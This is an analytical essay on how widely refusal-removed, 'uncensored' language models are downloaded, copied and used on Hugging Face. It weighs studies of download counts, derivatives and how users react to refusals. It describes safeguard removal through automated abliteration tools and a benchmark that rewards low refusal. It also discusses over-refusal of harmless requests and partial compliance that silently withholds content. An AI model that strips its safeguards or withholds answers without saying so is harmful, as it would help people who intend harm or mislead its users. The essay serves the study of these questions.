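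The top five accounts in Sokhansanj's data served 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 served 85.8%. These 20 accounts also hosted 54% of the repositories, so part of their lead comes from publishing more. They averaged about 8,000 downloads per repository, compared with about 1,500 for everyone else.

The largest account, mradermacher, had 21.5% of all downloads, mainly because it published 1,593 repositories, 18.5% of the total. Its repositories averaged about 5,800 downloads each, close to the average for the whole dataset, so its large share of downloads doesn't mean that its individual repositories were unusually popular.

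This concentration makes the 43.1 million downloads weaker evidence of what users prefer than they seem. Suppose an account gains a reputation for reliable files and people start downloading whatever it publishes. If it publishes many models with refusals removed, those models will be downloaded often, even if its followers would have been just as happy with ordinary ones. To check for this, we would need to know how often the same account's ordinary models were downloaded, but Sokhansanj counted only the uncensored ones.

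Comparing formats within the dataset is also difficult. Sokhansanj found signs of compression in 47.5% of the repositories, which had only 10.1% of the downloads. But mradermacher, which 10a Labs lists as the largest redistributor of compressed uncensored models, alone had 21.5% of the downloads. Both figures can be right only if many of mradermacher's compressed models were not labeled as compressed. Sokhansanj inferred compression from the models' descriptions without checking the files, and calls the results indicative.

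### The average in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*

A second study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, covers models up to July 2025 and reports an average of 15,461 downloads for the 11,598 models labeled uncensored. That is almost three times Sokhansanj's average for what seems to be the same kind of model.

The researchers used a different method to find these models. They first collected 17,104 language models, most by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" ("not safe for work"), and others by searching for the names of well-known models. They then built a network linking models to their parent models and training datasets. Starting from 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 1,218 known to have had safety training, they trained a program to classify the rest, partly by their connections in the network. For instance, a model was probably uncensored if its parent and training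 data both were.

The method seems to work for the definition they used. They tested 84 of the models it labeled uncensored and 22 it labeled censored on 55 harmful prompts. The models labeled uncensored responded without a recognizable refusal 69.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for those labeled censored. But their definition of uncensored includes models that were never aligned as well as models modified to remove refusals.

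This has a large effect on the downloads. Multiplying 11,598 models by 15,461 gives a total of about 179.3 million. The ten most downloaded models were the following:

| Model | Downloads (millions) | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 19.98 | Pretrained base model |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 12.03 | General assistant, lightly aligned |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.52 | General assistant, lightly aligned |
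| gpt-neo-1.3B | 10.03 | Pretrained base model |
| gpt-neo-2.7B | 8.47 | Pretrained base model |
| zephyr-7b-β | 6.87 | General assistant, lightly aligned |
| gpt-j-6b | 5.86 | Pretrained base model |
| gpt-neo-125m | 5.71 | Pretrained base model |
| pygmalion-6b | 3.03 | Role-play model built on gpt-j-6b |
| starchat-β | 2.56 | Coding assistant, lightly aligned |

Together they had 85.06 million downloads, or about 47% of the total. None appears to be a refusing model that someone modified to stop it refusing. Five are base models, which people download for research or to train their own models, and these five had about 50 million downloads. The GPT-Neo models are also old, and the smallest is about the same size as the model vLLM downloads for its tests, so automated software may account for many of their downloads.

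Without those ten models, the average falls from 15,461 to about 8,100. Leaving out the 15 other models that had more than a million downloads each brings it below 6,900, which is still more than a typical model in the group gets. Only 7.91% of the 11,598 models had over 10,000 downloads, so at least 92% were below the published average.

The list of most liked models, by contrast, includes r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity trained to answer questions censored in China, as well as dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b and WizardLM-13B-Uncensored. All three exist largely because someone wanted fewer restrictions, but none is among the ten most downloaded. People may like a model because they approve of its purpose, even if they don't have a computer that can run it. That seems quite likely for r1-1776, which is far too large for an ordinary computer.

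The average of 15,461 is therefore poor evidence of demand for models with their refusals removed. The most popular models in the group show that people download capable models with weak safeguards. This isn't surprising, because for years many of the best-known open models had weak safeguards. The download counts don't show whether those people would have minded a version that refused more.

### How this compares with the rest of the hub

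Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that about half of the models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads. The average of 5,500 downloads for uncensored models isn't comparable with that median, because a few very popular models dominate the average. Even if half of the uncensored models also had fewer than 200 downloads, their average could still be in the thousands.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* provides a better record of the hub as a whole. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to its weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per model per day. They left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads, an average of about 2,600 each.

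| Source | Models included | Average downloads | How downloads are counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 7,771 text models found by keyword, with counts available | About 5,500 | Public count, with repeats |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 11,598 language models classified as uncensored | 15,461 | Public count, with repeats |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | 851,000 models of all kinds | About 2,600 | One per user per model per day |

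The averages in this table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that uncensored models are two to six times as popular as other models. The first two include repeated requests, while the third mostly excludes them. The third also covers many models that can't refuse anything, such as programs that classify images or measure how similar two sentences are. Text generators accounted for only about 22% of downloads among the 2,875 most popular models, which the researchers examined more closely.

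The models in Sokhansanj's dataset had at most about 2% of the 2.2 billion downloads, leaving aside the 837 models without counts. The share could be much lower, because the dataset's total of 43.1 million would shrink if repeats were removed. If text generators have 22% of downloads across the whole hub, the models in the dataset had at most about 9% of text-generator downloads. So at least until 2025, the great majority of text-model downloads went to models that nobody advertised as uncensored. We can't tell from this whether uncensored models did better or worse than expected, because we don't know what share of comparable text models they were.

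Longpre and colleagues also noticed that old models collect a suspicious number of downloads, mostly from outdated software that keeps loading them. So their main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old when it was downloaded. The same rule would remove a large part of the downloads in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, since the GPT-Neo models date from 2021. Without the rule, models from a time when developers did little refusal training have several more years to collect downloads, which makes low refusal look more popular than it is.

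Downloads are heavily concentrated on the hub, though less than a widely repeated figure suggests. Hugging Face's March 2026 post attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes that share to 2,875 models, which is the number of different models that appeared in the weekly top 200 over 265 weeks. Hugging Face appears to have mistaken the weekly number for the total. Even so, 2,875 models are only about 0.15% of the hub.

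Before late 2022, the top 100 developers had over 90% of the hub's downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 later grew from 20% to more than 50%, though concentration began to rise again in 2025. In Sokhansanj's data on uncensored models, accounts outside the top 20 had only 14% of downloads. Uncensored models thus seem to depend on fewer suppliers than the hub as a whole, although the measures differ. Longpre and colleagues credit downloads of a derivative to the developer of the original model, while Sokhansanj credits them to the account that uploaded the derivative.

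### What the 2026 figures add

Hugging Face hosted many more models with refusals removed in 2026 than in 2024, but these counts are weaker evidence about downloads. According to an NPR report carried by WYSU at the end of May, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, puts the number at more than 6,500 in July, including models tagged "uncensored" or something similar.

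10a Labs counted about 12,200 models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It searched for 55 keywords, crawled the accounts of known producers and had GPT-5 sort the results, so it could find models that lacked the usual tags. About two thirds are compressed copies of other models on the list. The company didn't combine its counts with downloads, so they measure how much people published, not how much demand there was. The number of models could grow tenfold while total downloads also grew tenfold or stayed the same.

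The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times investigation, quotes the creator of an automated tool for removing refusals as saying that people had made more than 3,500 models with it since its release in 2025, and that these had over 13 million downloads. If so, the models averaged about 3,700 downloads each. That is less than Sokhansanj's 5,500, but these models were newer and had had less time to collect downloads. We don't know how the tool's creator counted, and he has reason to present it as popular.

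Alice, the company that worked with the Financial Times on the investigation, sells protection against dangerous AI behavior, so it has a reason to stress the scale of the problem. Orr's (2026) article for Alice, *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, refers to "millions of downloads" but gives no total. It also describes a test in which six models that Alice had altered itself complied with 96% to 100% of harmful requests. The test shows what the technique can do, but the models that people actually download may be less compliant. The claim of millions of downloads is still plausible, since Sokhansanj had counted 43.1 million the year before.

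### The comparison that would answer the question

Suppose someone removes the refusals from Heron, the imaginary chat model, and publishes the result as Heron-Free. After six months, Heron has two million downloads and Heron-Free has 20,000. This gap wouldn't show that users prefer refusals, because Heron came out first, has a company's name on it, and may be the default in several popular programs. Some of Heron's downloads even come from people who plan to remove the refusals themselves.

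A better comparison would be with another hobbyist's version of Heron that kept its refusals and has the same size, file format and age. Age matters a lot because engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's March 2026 post. A model released two months before another may therefore already be past its peak.

Ideally, the same account would have published both versions, which would rule out differences in reputation. Accounts such as RichardErkhov make this possible. He has compressed more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs identified 364 of these copies as uncensored. For each of the 364, one could look for an ordinary derivative of the same parent that he compressed at about the same time.

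A researcher would then have to repeat the comparison for many families and keep one unusually popular model from deciding the result. Suppose that in five families the refusal-removed version has 1.5, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 40 times as many downloads as its counterpart. The average ratio is 8.9, which suggests a very strong preference for models that refuse less. But the median is 1.2, and in two families the version that kept its refusals was downloaded more. Five families would be too few to tell whether models that refuse less are generally downloaded more.

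Downloads per model could also mislead if many people publish nearly identical versions. If ten hobbyists each remove Heron's refusals and 10,000 people want the result, each version gets about 1,000 downloads. An ordinary fiction version with no competitors could get 3,000 and look three times as popular, although fewer people wanted it. So the researcher should also total the downloads of all refusal-removed versions of each parent model and compare them with the totals for other kinds of derivative.

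Even a carefully matched comparison would mix the effect of the label with the effect of the behavior. People who search for "uncensored" find Heron-Free because of its name or card, before they know how it behaves. Comparing models that have the same label but refuse at different rates could separate the two effects. If users care about the behavior and not only the label, the models that refuse less should gain more downloads over time as users share their experiences.

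The best study so far of what makes Hugging Face models popular does not examine refusal. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models on 31 features, such as model card length, number of code examples, model size and whether the model was compressed. They started with nearly 2.7 million models and kept only those that were at least six months old, were at least about 300 megabytes and had at least two likes. The likes requirement cut the number from 967,002 to 66,909.

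They then trained a program to tell the top 10% of models by monthly downloads from the bottom 80%. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Popular models tended to have longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. Longer cards don't necessarily cause downloads, since well-known developers probably write better documentation and would attract users anyway. Still, the program predicted popularity fairly well without any information about refusal. A refusal-removed model with a detailed card may get more downloads than an ordinary model with an empty one for reasons unrelated to refusal, so a matched comparison should also account for documentation.

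Wu and colleagues also found that their program predicted less accurately when they trained it on one kind of publisher or model and tested it on another. Patterns that hold for companies may therefore not hold for hobbyists, who publish most models with refusals removed. This is another reason to compare hobbyists' models with each other.

Their method could be extended to refusal by testing each model on a fixed set of harmful requests and adding the result as a 32nd feature. The main obstacle is that someone has to run every model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that installing one takes ten minutes or more, which ruled out testing all 700,000. But a matched comparison needs far fewer. Two models from each of 200 families would take about 67 hours to install one after another, at ten minutes each. The refusal results could then be compared with the weekly download history that Longpre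 and colleagues have released.

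## Are models that refuse less copied and built upon more?

People often republish models whose refusals have been removed. 10a Labs found about 2.4 compressed copies on Hugging Face for every such model. But no published study appears to give the same ratio for comparable models that kept their refusals, so we can't tell whether 2.4 is high or low. There is even less evidence about how often people build new models on those with refusals removed.

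### Why derivatives are closer to offspring than downloads are

Unlike a download, a published derivative of Heron adds a model to the hub that other people can find, download and modify in turn. The number of derivatives is therefore a closer equivalent to biological fitness than the number of downloads, because fitness is about having offspring that can have offspring themselves.

However, people seldom build on a quantized copy. Someone who wants to train Heron-Mix further will usually start from the full-precision file, not the version rounded to 4 bits. A quantized copy can still lead people to build on the original, since someone who tries Heron-Mix-Small on a laptop and likes it may go back to Heron-Mix and train that. Some quantized copies are also made for further training. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives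 on the hub is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train versions of other people's models.

Fine-tunes and merges are more likely to have descendants, though most fine-tunes have no fine-tunes of their own. Laufer and colleagues recorded 191,072 fine-tunes with a known parent. Together these had 40,922 further fine-tunes, or about 0.21 each, so about 79% or more had none. A model that loses its refusals in fine-tuning will therefore usually have no further fine-tunes, unless it is one of the few that many people build on.

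A derivative can also exist without anyone using it. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, to pick out meaningful ones. The counts below have no download threshold.

### What 10a Labs counted

Of the 55 keywords 10a Labs searched for, 43 strongly suggest removed refusals and 12 do so only in some contexts. They include Chinese and Japanese terms. Together with a crawl of 15 prolific producers' accounts, the search turned up 17,727 repositories, which GPT-5 sorted as follows:

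| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Originals, whose makers removed the refusals | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked its answers against human judgments. We don't know how many refusal-removed models it missed or how many ordinary models it wrongly included. Confusing originals with copies would affect the ratio most. If a hobbyist removed Heron's refusals but published only a compressed version, GPT-5 might classify it as a copy of someone else's work. If 300 of the 8,164 repositories it classified as copies were originals, the correct ratio would be 2.1 instead of 2.4.

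Most people who remove refusals from models do not also compress and redistribute models. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed models. The compressed copies are therefore somewhat better evidence of demand, because someone other than the maker usually thought the model was worth compressing.

But the 8,164 copies reflect the decisions of far fewer people. Three accounts (mradermacher, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov) published 52% of the copies, and mradermacher alone published 36%. Production is more spread out, with 61% of producers publishing only one original, but 22 accounts still made 31% of the originals.

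### How many copies does each original get?

Dividing 8,164 copies by 3,471 originals gives 2.35 copies per original, which 10a Labs rounds to 2.4. If redistributors also compressed the 547 merges, those belong in the denominator, and the ratio falls to 2.0. Some copies may also come from originals published before January 2024, which the study didn't cover.

The average number of copies per original differs greatly between producers. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 originals published by huihui-ai, or about 9.4 each. The other 3,279 originals had about 6,364 copies, or 1.9 each. Huihui-ai's models therefore accounted for 22% of the copies, despite being only 5.5% of the originals.

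The models in both groups have had their refusals removed, so that alone can't explain why one group gets five times as many copies as the other. Perhaps huihui-ai removes refusals more thoroughly, but 10a Labs didn't test the models. Huihui-ai may also have a better reputation or choose parent models that are already popular.

The same uncertainty applies to a model that the company Venice.ai commissioned from the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of uncensored models. It reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests, and redistributors made 73 copies of it. The low refusal rate may have attracted them, but so may Venice.ai's backing. The commission is clearer evidence of demand, because a company that sells access to uncensored models chose to have this one made.

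A second study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found a similar ratio. It classified 8,647 of its uncensored models as compressed, 1,620 as trained or fine-tuned, 744 as merged, and 548 as edited to remove refusals. That is about three compressed copies for every model in the other three categories combined. The study also counted models that were never aligned, so its ratio isn't specific to models whose refusals someone removed.

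### What is the ratio for ordinary models?

Copying changes the share of refusal-removed models on a hub only if those models get more or fewer copies than others. Suppose hobbyists have published 100 fine-tunes, ten of them with refusals removed, and each of those ten gets 2.4 compressed copies. If the other 90 get 2.4 copies each, the refusal-removed share of all models, including copies, stays at 10%. If the other 90 get one copy each, the share rises to about 16%, and if they get four each, it falls to 7%.

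Repackaging is common for all kinds of models, so an ordinary model will probably have some copies too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 in the sample of popular models it examined closely. Across the hub, three organizations that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

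The only figures available for ordinary models concern those released by large organizations. A table hosted on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists how many quantized copies people have made from each organization's base models:

| Organization | Base models | Quantized copies | Copies per base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 72 | 3,597 | 50 |
| Qwen | 271 | 9,564 | 35 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 672 | 22 |
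| Google | 350 | 3,187 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 240 | 1,507 | 6 |

All five averages are well above 2.4, and huihui-ai's 9.4 is about the same as Google's. These organizations are famous, and their models would attract copies whatever their refusal rates, so the high averages don't show that redistributors prefer models that refuse. The averages could also be too high if the table leaves out models that nobody has modified.

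Refusal-removed models should be compared with hobbyists' fine-tunes that kept their refusals. Refusal-removed models have a large advantage if those fine-tunes average half a copy each, but a disadvantage if they average three. Calculating that average wouldn't require running any models. *HuggingGraph* (2025) maps how language models on the hub descend from one another through fine-tuning, adapters, quantization and merging, and Laufer and colleagues have released a similar dataset. The main difficulty is that uploaders don't always declare which model theirs was made from. 10a Labs couldn't determine which company's model was behind 6.3% of the repositories it studied, mostly copies of models with custom names.

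### Do people build on refusal-removed models?

The only direct evidence 10a Labs offers on this question is the number of merges, which is 547, or about one for every six originals. We don't know whether this ratio is unusual, because nobody has published the same ratio for ordinary fine-tunes.

The study has no category for a fine-tune that someone built on a refusal-removed model for another purpose. Suppose a writer takes Heron-Free and trains it on detective stories. GPT-5 might discard the result as a false positive, or count it as an original even though the writer didn't remove any refusals. Either way, the results don't show that the writer chose to build on Heron-Free instead of Heron, and we'd need to count such choices.

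Merges could still matter more than their number suggests. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) measured a model's influence by how often people downloaded its descendants, and found that merged language models had about 30% more influence than siblings that weren't merges. A refusal-removed model that enters a successful merge could pass on some of its behavior to many later models. But merging may not be the cause of this greater influence, since people probably choose promising models to merge. Merges' share of downloads has also fallen, from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

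### Do compressed copies inherit low refusal?

Compression alters a model's parameters, so it could change how often the model refuses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* compared 12 compressed models with the models they were made from. The original models answered 71.9% of the study's 55 harmful prompts without a recognizable refusal, and the compressed models answered 68.1%.

The answers were also nearly as harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated their harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average score fell from 4.47 to 4.39. So the compressed models were still giving harmful answers, not just nonsense that contained no refusal.

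The difference of about 4 points is small compared with the effect of deliberately removing refusals, which was more than 55 points in the same study. Models fine-tuned on uncensored data answered 77.6% of the prompts, while their parent models answered 20.6%. For models edited to remove refusals, the figures were 68.0% and 12.5%.

Compressed models thus seem to keep their parents' refusal rates, at least when the parents already refuse little. If redistributors did favor such models, the copies would have almost the same low refusal rate, and the modification term in the Price equation would be close to zero. All 12 compressed models came from parents with weak safeguards, so the test doesn't show whether compression also preserves the refusals of a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests.

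### Do requests turn demand into copies?

Selection could work through redistributors even if they don't care about refusal. Suppose someone hears about Heron-Free, but the full-precision file is too big for her laptop, so she asks a redistributor to compress it. Once the compressed copy is on the hub, other people with laptops can use it too, and some of them recommend it. If users request refusal-removed models more often than equally good ordinary ones, redistributors who fill those requests will make more copies of the refusal-removed models.

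The redistributor mradermacher runs a public request system with roughly 3,000 discussions, and 10a Labs observed cases in which redistributors compressed models in response to requests, not simply because a producer had released something new. But 10a Labs doesn't report what people asked for. Someone could use the discussions to compare refusal-removed models' share of requests with their share of the models published at the time.

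Redistributors also take requests for models that haven't had refusals removed. Quant Factory compresses models on request, and those on its page include IBM's ordinary Granite models. The account mradermacher aims to fill gaps, according to its profile, especially for older or obscure models and big ones that are hard to compress. A redistributor that looks for neglected models has less reason to copy those that others have already compressed. This evens out the number of copies across models, so such copies are weak evidence that a model was popular.

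The account Triangle104 is a much clearer case of selection, because it searched for uncensored models by keyword. Without its 936 copies of refusal-removed models, the overall ratio would be 2.1 instead of 2.4. However, it chose models by their label, not directly by their behavior.

### How specialized are the redistributors?

10a Labs also reports the percentage of each redistributor's output that consists of uncensored models, which it calls "selectivity". This is 80% for mradermacher, 74% for Triangle104, 45% for mlx-community (a group that converts models for Apple computers) and 6% for RichardErkhov. If the 80% figure is right, mradermacher, the largest redistributor, works mainly on models with refusal removed, which would suggest that it copies them partly because they refuse less.

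The percentages don't fit the definition, though. RichardErkhov's 364 uncensored copies are given as 6% of his models, but the same table lists more than 26,000 models for him, so the correct figure is 1.4%. The 45% for mlx-community looks doubtful too, because its 218 copies would then mean that a community of about 4,000 members had published fewer than 500 models.

10a Labs probably didn't divide by the number of each account's models that turned up in its search, because RichardErkhov alone would then have supplied about 5,700 false positives, more than the 5,367 the whole search produced. Whatever the explanation, the 80% for mradermacher is unreliable. If 10a Labs underestimated that account's output by as much as it did RichardErkhov's, the real figure is about 19%.

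RichardErkhov's 1.4% suggests that a model with its refusals removed can get copied simply because someone is compressing models in bulk. It doesn't show whether he favors such models even slightly, since we don't know how common they were among the models he could have compressed.

### Why did production surge in late 2025?

The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month between January 2024 and October 2025 to about 338 a month between November 2025 and early March 2026. In November 2025, an automated tool made removing refusals much easier. People used it for 132 originals that month, 55.5% of the total, and for 54% of new originals in early 2026.

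The timing strongly suggests that the surge came mainly from supply. Removing refusals used to take technical knowledge. Once it no longer did, the number of producers grew from about 640 to 1,055. One account published models from 72 base-model families in 79 days. Someone who can produce a new model nearly every day doesn't need to expect much demand for each one.

The tool may not explain the whole increase. If it made about 55% of the 338 originals a month, people made roughly 150 a month without it, up from 89 before. Growing demand could have contributed, but so could the growth of the hub, where the number of models nearly doubled in 2025, according to Hugging Face. Some of the 150 may also have been made with the tool but not labeled, because 21% of all originals carried no sign of how they were made.

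Even after the surge, refusal-removed originals were a small part of what people published. In the first seven months of 2026, the hub gained 180 to 210 derivatives of Qwen models a day, according to the report quoted by Constellation Research. That is roughly 5,500 to 6,400 a month, so the 338 refusal-removed originals from all families equaled about 6% of the new Qwen derivatives.

The surge also isn't selection under the Price equation, because removing refusals counts as modification. If 50 people strip the refusals from Heron, Heron gains 50 derivatives, which makes a model that refuses look more successful.

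Producers of uncensored models also seem to follow the popularity of ordinary models. The share of new uncensored models, including copies and merges, that came from Chinese base models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models. If so, a base model that becomes popular for its abilities will soon have versions with refusals removed.

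The growth in applications is better evidence of demand. In mid-2024, people published about 30 new applications a month on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. By late 2025, they published 140 to 188 a month. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, so the surge in new originals can't have caused the acceleration.

But this growth doesn't show that developers increasingly preferred models that refuse less. 10a Labs links it to Ollama maturing, which made such models easier to use. Thirty percent of the applications use models from the Dolphin family, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. The number of applications built on ordinary models may have grown just as fast, but 10a Labs didn't count those.

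If demand had grown as quickly as production, we'd expect the number of copies per original to hold steady. 10a Labs doesn't report how this ratio changed, but we can estimate it roughly from its other figures. Uploads of uncensored models peaked at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026. About 338 a month were originals, which leaves 541 to 739 copies and merges, or 1.6 to 2.2 per original. The ratio over the whole period, also counting merges, was 2.5. Redistributors so far don't seem to have kept up with new originals, though copying may lag behind production.

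## Do users want models that refuse less?

Users generally prefer an answer to a refusal. But most of the evidence comes from harmless or ambiguous requests, so it is a much weaker guide to how many people want help with harmful ones.

These two wishes are easy to confuse because one model can satisfy both. Suppose a nurse gets tired of Heron refusing her questions about drug overdoses and switches to Heron-Free, a version with refusals removed, which answers them. Heron-Free would also advise a poisoner, but she never finds that out. If thousands of people switch for her reasons, low refusal of harmful requests will spread along with the answers they wanted. Heron's developer could win back the nurse, but not the poisoner, by fixing the mistaken refusals.

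### Votes against refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, receive answers from two models and vote for the answer they prefer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons with a classifier that distinguishes ethical refusals from technical ones. An ethical refusal cites possible harm or a norm, while a technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to current data. According to Kireyev's (2026) summary in *RAW*, ethical refusals cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. The 36% is below half presumably because users can also declare a tie.

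This large penalty doesn't show that Arena users want help with harmful requests. A refusal is categorized as "ethical" based on the reason the model gives, so the request itself may be harmless. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program on the grounds that violence is wrong. The drop may also overstate how much users dislike these refusals, because if both models refused the same prompt, users had little reason to vote for either, and both win rates fell.

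*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. Developers often use AI judges as a cheap substitute for human ratings, so a developer who chooses between versions of a model this way could end up with one that refuses more than its users like.

### Do people leave after a refusal?

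Users give up nothing by voting against a refusal and may keep using the model, so Kireyev measured whether people continued the conversation. Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would be misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to write fewer messages whatever the model does.

To get around this, Kireyev used the fact that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. For example, in each of two conversations with the model Vicuna-13b, the user asked for a speech like those gangsters give to their younger brothers, but "a little more violent". The user wrote nothing more after the model refused in one conversation, but continued after it answered in the other. Kireyev compared many conversations with similar prompts, adjusting for their content and for a risk score from an automated moderation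 tool.

The data covered 15 models, four of them in two different sets of conversations, which gave 19 estimates. Thirteen were precise enough to interpret. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, the true effect could have been zero. The adjustment changed some estimates a great deal. For Koala-13b, it reduced the gap between refused and answered conversations from 21 points to about 3.

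The effect of a refusal also depended on who was using the model. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in one sample of users and 2.9 in another. With GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed, if anything, to make people write more, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. When users of that model wrote something after a refusal, 78% of their messages repeated or escalated the request. By Kireyev's measure, these persistent users seem unbothered by refusals, but they would probably be among the first to switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

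Kireyev's results don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The study included every prompt above a very low risk score, so violent fiction such as the gangster speech counted alongside dangerous requests. Many of the users were enthusiasts or testers on research-related sites, and Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products. The study shows that refusals on touchy subjects led some people to leave conversations, but not that those people went on to look for or download an uncensored model.

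### How much of the dislike is for the manner of refusing?

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate eight chatbot answers each. Before each answer, participants read a neutrally worded request and a motive to imagine. With a request for classic jokes, for example, the harmless motive was to compile a coffee-table book, and the malicious one was to find jokes that could be reworked to offend particular groups. The chatbot then either answered fully or responded in one of four other ways:

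- a bare refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal with an offer of help on a related, safer topic
- partial compliance, which meant giving vague, general information without saying that anything was missing

Participants liked full answers best and bare refusals least. Partial compliance lowered ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Explanations and offers of other help fell in between, with explanations rated slightly higher.

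A better manner of refusing would probably remove less than half of the dislike. Partial compliance changes more than the manner, because it also gives people some information. A refusal with an explanation is a better test of manner, and it helped less. Partial compliance may also have done well because participants didn't notice that the chatbot was holding something back. They rated each answer immediately, and someone who later tried to use the vague advice might be more annoyed than by a plain refusal.

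Kireyev found something similar in real conversations. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals made users 16.6 percentage points less likely to send another message, and long refusals made them 9.6 points less likely. Length might not explain the whole difference, because the model may have given short and long refusals to different kinds of requests.

People also dislike refusals that have nothing to do with safety. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with a system that said it couldn't answer than with one that gave a false answer, perhaps because they didn't always recognize the answer as false. Explanations made individual refusals considerably more acceptable, but average satisfaction stayed slightly below that of people who saw no refusals. So at least some of the penalty that Pasch found for ethical refusals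 probably comes from not getting an answer rather than from objections to the model's ethics.

Zheng and colleagues come closest to measuring demand for harmful help when they compare motives. Motive made almost no difference overall. Participants preferred full answers even when imagining a malicious purpose, and they rated refusals somewhat lower than when imagining a harmless one. This is weak evidence about people who really have malicious purposes, because the participants were pretending and the researchers had checked that none of the answers contained anything harmful. A participant who imagined wanting to offend people, for example, might have received a list of ordinary jokes.

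The same study suggests that developers could make refusals less unpopular without answering more harmful requests. The researchers found that the nine language models they tested rarely used partial compliance. They also tested six reward models, which score answers to guide a model's training, and these often ranked partial compliance last.

### A benchmark that rewards low refusal

Some publishers treat a low refusal rate as a selling point. Nous Research, which publishes the Hermes family of open-weight models, built a test called RefusalBench to measure refusals. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 166 prompts, which cover 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model scores by answering in 29 of the categories and by refusing in the other three, which cover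 harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

Many studies measure refusal by searching answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that", which wrongly counts answers that start with a refusal but then help anyway. Using an AI judge avoids this error. GPT-5 mini often answers this way, so in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) its refusal rate was 32.8% with phrase searching and 20.9% with an AI judge.

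Some of the RefusalBench scores were as follows:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

Nous made the largest Hermes 4 model from Llama 3.1 405B, so Nous's training seems to have reduced refusals a lot. But these scores aren't the share of prompts a model answered. If all the categories were the same size, a model that answered everything would score about 91, and one that refused everything would score about 9.

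Teknium and colleagues complain that other models show "policy rigidity", meaning that they stress their rules even when a prompt is clearly fictional. According to their report, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers in such cases, while Hermes 4 was more willing to stay in character. This complaint is about harmless requests, but RefusalBench measures something broader, because in 29 of its categories every refusal lowers the score, whether or not the refusal was a mistake. A model could therefore improve its score either by handling harmless fictional requests better or by helping people who intend harm.

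The benchmark shows what one publisher, Nous, thinks its customers want, but not whether they want it. Nous also had an interest in designing a test on which its own model would do well.

### What people use uncensored models for

The descriptions of uncensored models give some idea of how their makers expect people to use them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched the descriptions of its 11,598 models for 61 tags, grouped into ten functions. In a manual check of 100 models, the method was right for 93. The most common functions were general uncensored content (5,056 models), sexual role-play (3,446), other sexual content (2,411) and explicit storytelling (2,369). Professional uses were much rarer, with 807 models for unrestricted coding, 413 for offensive cybersecurity and 390 for medical advice and anatomy. Many models had more than one function, so these numbers overlap.

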